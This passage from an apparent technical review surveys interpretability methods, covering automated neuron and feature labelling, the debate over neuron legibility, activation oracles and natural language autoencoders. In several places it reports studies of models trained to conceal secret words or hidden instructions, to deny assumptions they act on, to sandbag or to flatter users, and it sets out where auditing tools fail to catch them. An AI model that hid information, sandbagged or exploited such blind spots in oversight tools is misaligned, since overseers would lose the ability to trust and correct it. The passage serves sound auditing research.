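Bills and colleagues did propose a causal score. They replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measure how much the target model's predictions change, then compare this with the change from fixing the neuron at its average value:

score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average value)

If fixing the neuron at its average shifts the predictions by 0.10 and using the simulated activations shifts them by 0.04, the score is 0.6. Calculating this score takes a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation instead.

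Descriptions in ordinary language can also be ambiguous. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", and it is unclear whether that covers mozzarella, lasagne or both. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", may or may not include question marks. Two people could each interpret the same description reasonably, test it and reach opposite verdicts. Huang, Geiger and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium. That would bring labelling closer to decompiling, but the descriptions would have to be precise enough to run.

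### Labelling features by the million

Sparse autoencoder features are easier to label than neurons, but there are many more of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source system for labeling features and scoring the labels. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. This costs about $200 per million features.

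Scoring takes most of the compute. Simulation requires a prediction for every token, and most of these predictions are spent on zeros because an SAE feature is inactive on almost all tokens. Paulo and colleagues therefore use simpler scoring methods. In detection, a language model reads the description and decides which whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. Embedding scoring uses a small model to measure whether the description is closer in meaning to passages that activate the feature than to others.

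| Scoring method | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation, cheaper version | $3,600 | 0.60 |

Fuzzing scores agreed with human ratings better than simulation scores did, at less than a fifth of the cost, though the human ratings covered only 81 features. Fuzzing can mislead when a description names the right word but the wrong context, because the marks will often still look correct. For example, a feature for "stop" after "don't" could score well with the label "the word 'stop'". Detection is more likely to catch that mistake, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

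At these prices, labelling the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $6,000. Checking the labels would cost about $176,000 with detection and over $1 million with simulation. Either method is far more practical than having people do the work.

The choice of passages matters as much as the choice of score. When the explainer was given only the passages with the strongest activations, it wrote precise descriptions that failed on weaker ones. When it was given examples from the whole range, some descriptions became too broad to be informative. A researcher who both writes and tests descriptions on the strongest activations will not notice that they fail on weaker ones. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, in *Beyond Top Activations*, criticize studies that use human raters for the same reason.

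Rare features are a problem for any method based on samples. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never activated in 10 million tokens, so the explainer had no examples to work from. Some of these features do activate on text closer to the SAE's training data. But a feature for an unusual kind of misbehaviour might well be rare too, and would be among the most worth labelling.

Paulo and colleagues also tried describing features by their effects on the model's output. The texts that activated one feature had no simple connection, but the feature made the target model produce words related to reputation. To score such a description, they amplify the feature, let the target model write, and measure whether the resulting text makes the description more predictable to another language model. Features with poor input descriptions did slightly better on this test than features with good ones.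 A bad label may therefore mean only that the explainer looked at what activates the feature instead of what the feature does.

### Proposing and testing rival descriptions

A researcher who suspected that a neuron responds to "stop" would test it on "won't stop", "bus stop" and "don't halt" before settling on a description. A language model can do the same if it has access to the target model. Bills and colleagues raised their descriptions' scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, then having it revise the descriptions after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

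Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, turn this into a longer loop. Their agent keeps several competing descriptions of an SAE feature. For each one, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that should not, runs them through the target model and records the results. It ranks the descriptions on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and revises them based on where they failed. If two very different descriptions do equally well, it reports both and labels the feature polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) goes further by sorting a neuron's activations into groups by meaning and describing each group.

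The first description of one feature was "expressions related to knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting". After testing, every revised version mentioned informal French, which the first had missed. The loop of testing and revising took 13 calls to a language model instead of one and cost 0.6 cents with GPT-4o mini.

The overall results are weak evidence that revising a description improves it. A revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet (which was tested on only 60 features). But each original was ranked against as many as four revisions. With four revisions, if all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. By that standard, GPT-4o mini's revisions were worse than its first attempts, and the other two models did about as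 well as chance. A fair test would compare the original with only the final revision.

The tests are also noisy. Two of the revised descriptions of the French feature have nearly the same wording, both about informal French in discussions of technology. Prompts written to fit one of them activated the feature 2.5 standard deviations more than the control prompts did, while prompts written to fit the other activated it 0.7 standard deviations less. The difference probably comes from the particular prompts the agent wrote, not from the descriptions.

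The agent did better when it had something definite to find. In a small transformer with most of its weights set to zero, other researchers had spent about a day identifying four neurons that handle quotation marks in Python code. The agent found two of the four in under two minutes.

### The case that neurons are legible after all

For several years, most researchers accepted that neurons were hopeless as units of analysis and that they needed SAEs or something similar. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had first suggested having GPT-4 explain neurons in the 2023 study, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata calls the argument a "working hypothesis". It comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company that stands to gain if networks turn out to be easy to interpret.

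A well-known polysemantic neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition is the cause, cats and cars share a neuron only because they rarely interfere with each other. Many other pairings would have worked nearly as well, so knowing that the neuron responds to cats barely helps to predict what else it responds to.

Cammarata thinks most such neurons come from a more orderly process, which the essay calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern and, during training, comes to detect related ones too. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic, but each step makes sense given the one before. If this is right, it should be possible to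 trace how a neuron came to respond to an odd combination of patterns. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and reports that they spread to related concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

The essay offers two more arguments from image models. When Cammarata first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, raised that to 99 to 100%. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that neurons in the smaller versions should combine unrelated concepts, but they covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car.

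The other argument concerns the circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, which introduced superposition to the field. The network appeared to spread a car feature across several dog neurons to store it for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that nobody has published a second example. This weakens the original evidence for superposition but does not rule it out elsewhere.

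For language models, the essay's figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in many current models can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. The 2023 study found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two studies used different models, tools and standards, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure how much networks have changed. Cammarata says the 90% depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

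### Goodfire's four tests

The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which many of the neurons are divided into groups called experts and a component called a router sends each token to a few of these groups. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations on each token, the model's loss (its average error in predicting text) rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that the model's predictions depend mostly on the strong activations, so these are the ones a description has to get right.

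Agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons after running experiments on them, and the researchers tested the descriptions in four ways:

- Detection: a language model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. The comparison was with random text.
- Simulation: the researchers switched the neuron off and substituted activations predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that a substitute could repair.
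- Input synthesis: a language model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.
- Mode classification: this test concerns the separate jobs, or modes, of a neuron. The paper's headline results do not include a figure for it.

The simulation result is the most impressive because it measures an effect on the model's output, which GPT-4's descriptions in 2023 mostly failed to predict. Input synthesis also shows that the descriptions do more than summarize passages the explainer has already seen. Detection is much weaker evidence because random text is easy to tell apart from text on the neuron's own topic, so a label that wrongly included 2001 along with 2000 would still score very well.

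These three results provide little evidence about rare cases. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would be right nearly all the time, but it would mislead someone trying to work out why the model made a mistake in a passage about a storm.

### Whether superposition is real

Anthropic researchers took the opposing view in 2023 in their Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of papers, arguing that researchers need SAEs or something similar to separate a network's features. They had trained small networks in which superposition arose on its own, provided that each useful feature appeared only rarely in the data. Text seems to meet that condition, since most passages have nothing to do with Colorado or John the Ripper. Paulo and colleagues' results fit the Anthropic view, since SAE features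 scored significantly higher than neurons even when the team counted only the most active neurons on each token.

Other work from 2026 supports Goodfire. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can trace circuits through neurons using about as few units as they would need with SAE features. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A fact was usually spread over many neurons, but most of them were related to it.

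*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most direct challenge to Goodfire's numbers. It measures how many neurons 23 open models need to keep on each token if their loss may rise by 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Goodfire reports that its method keeps 7.8% of the active neurons, but this leaves out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the method keeps about 18%. These results give good reason to doubt that the model is as sparse as the headline suggests, but they do not show that the neurons are hard to describe. The same researchers plan a separate study of the 90% claim.

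Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is more need to save space, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference between concepts that appear together. If Linsefors is right, neurons could be fairly easy to interpret even if the vectors that pass between layers are not. This view seems to fit the present evidence better than either extreme, although the argument rests partly on toy models.

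### What a complete set of labels leaves out

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested how useful labelled neurons are in practice. Neurons chosen partly by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models. These results are useful, but in each case the researchers knew roughly what they were looking for, or had an unaltered model to compare with.

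Predicting what a whole network will do takes more than descriptions of its parts, because the behaviour also depends on how the parts connect. Two models whose neurons have identical descriptions can respond to the same question in opposite ways. Suppose each model has one neuron for "asks about a drug dose" and another for "the user is a doctor". Each neuron has an activation of 1 when its description applies and 0 otherwise, and the model refuses whenever a weighted sum of the two activations is above zero. In the first model, the weights are 1 and −1. A dose question gives a sum of 1 if it comes from a member of the public and 0 if it comes from a doctor, so the model refuses the public and answers the doctor. In the second model, the weights are −1 and 2. The sums are now −1 for the public and 1 for the doctor, so the model answers the public and refuses the doctor.

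Real networks have far more connections than this. A person reading one label per second would need about 79 hours to read the descriptions of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token, and would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Language models read much faster, and some researchers have them trace circuits or describe a whole activation vector at once instead of labelling its parts.

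Labels also depend on the text used to write them. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring descriptions might fail on unfamiliar text, because they describe a correlation rather than the mechanism behind it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour nobody had yet seen. The inputs that cause such behaviour may be the ones missing from the text used to write the labels.

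## Training a language model to answer questions about activations

An activation oracle takes in whole activation vectors and answers a researcher's questions about them, such as "Is this statement true?", rather than labelling a network's parts one at a time.

### How an activation oracle works

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the idea in *LatentQA*, which is also their name for the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. They compare it to teaching a language model to answer questions about images, where the model also has to take in input that isn't text.

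Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the target model registers a film review as positive. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, do it as follows:

1. The target model processes the review, and the researcher records its residual stream at three tokens, say after layer 18.
2. The researcher writes a prompt for the oracle: "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The three separate question marks are placeholders.
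3. While the oracle processes this prompt, a program inserts one recorded activation at each placeholder.
4. The oracle writes an answer, as any language model would.

Pan and colleagues insert the activation in place of the placeholder's embedding, the vector that a model first looks up for each token. Karvonen and colleagues add it to the oracle's residual stream one layer later, after adjusting its length:

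h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, v is the recorded activation, and the bars mean length. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 50), then v / |v| is (0, 1), and the sum is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). An activation of (0, 500) would give the same sum, so the oracle can accept vectors of very different sizes.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Training changes only a small set of added weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, this takes about 10 hours on a single high-end chip.

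The training questions need known answers. Pan and colleagues get them by instructing the target model to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and then asking about the assistant's manner. Some of the activations come only from the user's message and the reply, so the oracle can't simply read off the instruction. Karvonen and colleagues reuse these questions and add two much larger sets:

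| Training task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came before (or after) these? |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| Instructions to the model | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |

Predicting nearby text needs no labels because the text supplies the answer, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like. But recovering text from activations makes up 60% of the oracle's training, which later made its successes hard to interpret.

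### Finding what a model hides

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that had been further trained to conceal information or behave in undesirable ways. The oracles' training had used activations only from the original versions.

One group of 20 models played a form of Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers prompted each model to reveal the word, recorded its activations on that prompt, and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Other models followed instructions hidden in an encoded string without disclosing them. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the earlier methods, although prompting the model in the right way worked better than either. The oracle also beat earlier interpretability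 methods on models that acted on an assumption about the user's gender but denied making it.

The fourth task was to discover what a model's extra training had been about. Six models had been trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice on extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the activations of the altered and original models on a harmless request for a joke, and an AI agent used the oracle's descriptions to investigate. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, the same as with the best earlier method. A score of 2 meant that the agent had identified the subject of the training, and five of the six models otherwise behaved so normally that there was little more to find.

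These are good results for a method that needs only one question per task. However, for each of the three secret-keeping tasks, the researchers wrote two questions and used whichever did better on a separate set of prompts.

### Right answers that come from somewhere else

An oracle can give a correct answer without detecting anything about the target model's state. Suppose the target model is working on a modular arithmetic problem, and the oracle reports that the model "is uncertain about modular arithmetic". The oracle may have detected uncertainty, or it may have recovered the words "modular arithmetic" from the activation and built a plausible sentence around them. Researchers call the second possibility text inversion, and an answer produced this way is almost no use to someone who already has the text.

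In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B by Pan and colleagues' method and asked it for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. It averaged 64%. Ordinary Llama, given the input text instead of activations, also averaged 64%. The researchers then trained a separate model to rebuild the text from the activations. Ordinary Llama again averaged 64% when given only the rebuilt text, so the activations contained enough of the text for text inversion to account for the whole score.

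Researchers can control for text inversion by putting the same question to a language model that is given only the text. If that model does as well as the oracle, the test gives no evidence that the oracle can do more than recover text. A stricter control keeps the text identical and changes the target model's state.

The oracle may also know the answer already, since it is a language model itself and usually a copy of the target. To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained a target on biographies of invented people, then had an oracle that had not learned about them answer questions using the target's activations. When each person's details matched their name, such as a typical Portuguese name with Portugal, the oracle named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details so that the names gave no clue, it was right only 3% of the time. They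 also reversed the setup, so that the oracle had learned about the people and the target had not. The oracle still gave the favourite food from the biography 45% of the time, although the target's activations did not contain that fact.

A simpler control for shared knowledge is to run the oracle without activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) reports this test on Qwen3, a Chinese model that has information about politically sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre but avoids discussing them. When given the model's activations, the oracle correctly reported that the model was hiding information, but it sometimes revealed more without any activations. The oracle's extra training had apparently weakened its own censorship, and its answers came mostly from what it had already learned rather than from the target model.

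Some of what oracles get right could not have come from the text or their prior knowledge, though this signal is weak. Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled-biography test, in which the text contained only a name and the oracle had never seen the biographies. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, against 5% for untrained copies, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

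Anthropic, in its summary of the same research, raises the concern that an oracle could infer something the target model had not. For example, the target model's activations may contain several clues that a user is Irish without representing that conclusion, and the oracle could infer it from those clues. Running the oracle without activations would not expose this, because the clues come from the activations.

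### Where the released oracles failed

Jakkli and colleagues tried the publicly released Qwen3 oracles on tasks that a safety researcher might care about. They asked 77 questions about the target model's reasoning on problems in mathematics, physics and logic. Another language model judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic, and vague answers are hard to prove wrong. More specific answers were often invented. On one problem about arranging objects, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA", which had nothing to do with the problem.

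The test that controlled most directly for text inversion used 25 pairs of problems. In one pair, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area, which was not enough to solve the problem. The target model's reasoning on both versions contained some of the same neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to". The researchers gave the oracle activations from 54 of these phrases and asked whether information was missing. Only the earlier context differed between versions, yet the oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing, and when nothing was missing, it still reported missing information 59% of the time.

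This result is damaging, but the oracle may not be the only cause. The researchers made the problem incomplete, but the target model may not have detected this, and its activations might then contain no sign of it.

Another test concerned sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The target model had to choose between two answers to a moral dilemma. When the prompt hinted at the user's preference, the model switched to that answer and defended it without mentioning the user. The oracle had to tell these transcripts from ones without a hint. Jakkli and colleagues measured its success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average. The oracle reached 0.60 and a simple probe 0.77, but the probe was scored on its own training data, so its result is probably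 too high. With only ten transcripts of each kind, random scores would do at least as well as the oracle nearly a quarter of the time.

The researchers asked the oracle for the target model's answers to arithmetic problems before the target model had written anything. The oracle kept answering "10" and "12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8369.

The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to reconsider, but mostly when the reason was in the nearby text. In one case, the model had used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391 and then wrote "Wait". The researchers rewrote the earlier reasoning to check the last digit instead, and took activations from the same ". Wait," tokens. The oracle's answer correctly changed from algebraic identities to digit checking, but the words "units digit" came immediately before the tokens it was reading. Every correct update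 in this experiment restated a keyword that came immediately before those tokens.

The oracles succeeded on tasks closer to their training. An oracle detected when the researchers had steered a model weakly toward talking like a pirate, although the model's output was nearly identical to normal and a language model reading that output failed to detect the change. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an oracle retrained by Karvonen and colleagues' method scored between 84% and 92.5% on three kinds of classification absent from its training, where guessing would score 50%. One was identifying the language of a text, which text inversion could also do.

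### How the wording of a question changes the answer

The question is part of the oracle's input, so the oracle can take its answer from there instead of from the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that scores moved by about 10% in either direction under simple rewordings. One of their tests was about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. They give two wordings of the question:

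- "Why did the assistant answer with this?"
- "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?"

The "why" question assumes that there is a reason and leaves the answer open-ended. The oracle can fail because the activation doesn't contain the reason, because the oracle can't put the reason into words, or because it gives a different true answer, such as "the user asked." The "did" question names one motive and needs only a yes or no. If the user had asked how to bypass an electronic lock, ethical concern would be an obvious guess, so an oracle that had recovered only the topic could correctly answer yes. A higher score on the "did" question would not necessarily mean that the oracle had read more from the activation.

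Asking about a rival explanation, such as whether the assistant didn't know the answer, helps check the oracle's response. An oracle that answers yes to both questions is probably agreeing with whatever it is asked. It also helps to ask about transcripts on the same topic in which the assistant did its best.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this kind of invention. On a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle explained that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" to be memorable, which had nothing to do with the case. The researchers found such inventions harder to spot in an oracle than in a natural language autoencoder, which is given no question to confabulate around. Training their oracles to answer questions using a single narrow dataset probably worsened both the inventions and the sensitivity to wording.

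An open question can also make an oracle miss information that is clearly present. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used activations from text in which the target model had already written its answer. This was a positive control, a case where a working method has to succeed. The oracle was correct in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations. Only a closed question that listed the possible answers passed the control. Sixteen cases is a small sample, but the first wording also failed in two other set-ups, with 3 correct answers each time. If the researchers had used only that wording on earlier parts of the reasoning, they might have concluded that the model had not yet decided. A negative result is therefore weak evidence unless the same wording has passed a positive control.

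Closed questions have problems too. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the activation, and a model may favour whichever option comes last. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", putting the options in both orders and averaging the results. The paper also compared the scores the oracle gave to the two words, instead of just taking the word the oracle chose. These precautions reduce the effect of phrasing, but they don't establish what it would mean for a model to "believe" that it is in an evaluation.

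### Replies and repairs

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that some of the bad results came from how researchers scored the oracles. On their own sycophancy test, the original oracle got 50% of answers right, which is chance, because it kept saying "No". But it gave "Yes" a relatively higher score on sycophantic transcripts, and its AUC was 0.83. In their experience, changing "sycophantic" to "somewhat sycophantic" can shift accuracy by 20 percentage points, while AUC stays fairly stable. This correction is useful, but it can't explain the 0.60 that Jakkli and colleagues found, since that was already an AUC, so the two tests must differ in some other way.

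The original oracle also did better with more activations, averaging 1.26 out of 5 with one and 2.10 with fifty on questions about why a model was about to change course. With fifty, it did better than a copy of the target model that had the full text, so it was probably doing more than paraphrasing that text.

The main fix was to change the training questions. Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of the target model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The oracle receives activations only from the first part. The question has to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. For example, the activations may encode the method the model will use next before the model has written it down. Text inversion helps little with such a question, so training rewards the oracle for using information in the activations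 beyond the text.

The team also took activations from the target model's own writing, known as on-policy data, instead of from web pages. Predicting how the model continues its own text should depend more on what the model is representing than predicting how a web page continues, which mostly requires knowing the preceding text.

Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of tests for oracles that covers vagueness, invented details, sycophancy and several of the tasks on which the released oracles had failed. Scores are adjusted so that 0 is chance. The original recipe scored 0.244. Replacing only the questions raised this to 0.310, and using only on-policy text raised it to 0.274. All the changes together, including stronger injection of the activations and input from five neighbouring layers, raised it to 0.435. The team's abstract for the machine learning conference ICML, also titled *Building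 Better Activation Oracles*, reports no substantial gain from using several layers, so the benefit of that change is less certain. Bauer and colleagues call the improvement in capability marginal and the improvement in ease of use substantial, and say the oracles still frequently invent things.

Users can filter out some of the inventions by asking the same question repeatedly. On the Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. Repetition can't catch an error that the oracle makes every time, such as answering "10" to every sum. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the confidence an oracle states when asked is a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

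*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to turn the activation into text without seeing the question, so the question can't affect how that model reads the activation. A separate model then answers from the text alone, though it can still guess. But the first model learns by reconstructing the input, so this design relies on text inversion and may miss whatever the target model has worked out beyond its input.

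Specializing an oracle by training it on activations from the model under audit can make it less able to find what that model is hiding. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports this effect in Taboo models. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. A probe could still find the word inside the specialist oracle, so the information was present but did not reach the answer. One likely reason is that traces of the word were present throughout the oracle's training, whatever the correct answer was, so it learned to ignore them.

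## Training a language model to describe activations without asking it a question

An activation oracle can base its answer on the wording of the question rather than on the activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into text and the text back into an activation, avoids this problem because nobody asks it a question specific to the case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced NLAs in May 2026 and trained them for three Claude models and four open models.

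### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

The verbalizer, the model that writes the text, starts as a copy of the target model. It gets the same prompt for every activation, with instructions to describe the meaning of a vector. The activation replaces one token's embedding, as in Pan and colleagues' oracles, and the verbalizer writes up to about 500 tokens.

The reconstructor is also a copy of the target model, but without the layers above the one the activation came from. It takes the verbalizer's text as input, and a learned formula converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. The reconstructor is not given the original activation or the text the target model was processing.

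Training reduces the loss, which is the squared distance between the activation h and the rebuilt version, averaged over many activations:

loss = |h − rebuilt h|²

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. If h is (1, 0) and the reconstructor outputs (0.96, 0.28), the loss is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08.

The two models learn from this loss in different ways. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Its output numbers change smoothly with its weights, so calculus gives the adjustment to each weight that would move (0.96, 0.28) a little closer to (1, 0). The verbalizer outputs words, and "rabbit" can't be moved 1% of the way toward "mouse". Adjusting its weights only changes how likely it is to write each possible text, so it needs reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and training favours those that earn the most reward. Suppose the verbalizer writes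 three texts for one activation, and the reconstructor's errors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The average error is 0.3, so training makes the text with an error of 0.1 more likely and the text with an error of 0.5 less likely.

This process doesn't work with fresh copies of the target model, because a verbalizer that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. The researchers therefore give both models a warm start, using texts cut off at random points and Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of what a language model would need to keep track of at each cut. They train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to do the reverse. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to what it learned in the warm start. The loss doesn't require readable English, and some early runs without a warm start drifted into garbled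 text while their reconstructions kept improving.

### How much of an activation the text preserves

Researchers report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average loss) / (average loss from always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that ignores the text and always guesses the mean scores 0. Here is an example with two activations, whose mean is (0.5, 0.5):

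| Activation | Rebuilt version | Loss | Loss from guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.24 / 0.50 = 0.52. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the Claude models. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by roughly the same amount.

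The texts also became more informative on five tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on classification questions.

### The argument for not asking

An auditor often begins with a strange output and only a vague suspicion about its cause. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's texts mentioned Russian long before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine a question that would have led them to the same observation.

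They also argue that an unprompted statement is better evidence than an answer to a leading question. As an invented example, suppose an oracle answers yes to "Did the model take the user for a Russian speaker?" in 90% of the cases where it did and 60% of the cases where it did not. A yes is then only 1.5 times as likely when the model took the user for a Russian speaker as when it did not. Suppose also that an NLA mentions Russian in 30% of the cases where the model took the user for a Russian speaker and 1% of the cases where it did not. A mention is then 30 times as likely when the model did so. The absence of a mention is only weak evidence against this, because the NLA fails to mention Russian in 70% of the cases where the model took the user for a Russian speaker, compared with 99% of the cases where it did not.

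The warm start teaches the verbalizer what kind of thing to write, so Lin and Chanin (2026) are a little too generous when they describe its output, in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, as closer to a "raw" translation than to an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt to Claude "deliberately leads the witness". They ask what a language model must be "thinking about", suggest topics such as genre and expected next words, and require a final item about the end of the text. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that almost all the texts from the Gemma 3 12B NLA still follow this pattern, with a part on the type of document, a part that quotes the context and a part on the last token.

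In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how much of the warm start survives reinforcement learning. They added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's summaries for Qwen2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning removed it completely from the verbalizer's texts in under 100 of about 780 steps. When they instead had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries, 9% of the verbalizer's texts mentioned Carthage after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. A sentence repeated for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor, and it takes up space in a text of limited length.

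The argument for not asking a question therefore still holds for specific, unexpected content, such as a user being Russian, which nothing in the warm-start prompt suggests. It is much weaker for the kinds of statements the prompt encourages, such as "a noun must come next". It is also weaker for phrases about what the model is thinking, since Claude had instructions to write in those terms.

The auditor's expectations also affect the results through the choice of which activations to read, and an auditor who chooses the wrong ones could easily miss what a model is concealing. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word and found that activations from the start of the assistant's turn revealed the word far more often than activations from anywhere else. For six of the words, activations from an early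 layer revealed the word more reliably than those from the layer the NLA was trained on.

Reading more texts also raises the risk of a false alarm. If 1% of texts mention deception by mistake, and the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one of 50 texts does so is about 40%. An auditor looking for deception will therefore often find a mention of it even when the transcript is innocent. The auditor can account for this by deciding in advance what counts as a mention and applying the same rule to comparable transcripts where nothing is wrong.

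### The rabbit and the mouse

The best-known check on an NLA tests whether its text describes something that affects the output. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 usually ends the couplet with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model writes the second line, the NLA's text mentions a rabbit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited that text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one rebuilt activation from the other to get a steering vector. They then added this vector to the target model's activation at the line break:

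new h = h + α × |h| × (difference / |difference|)

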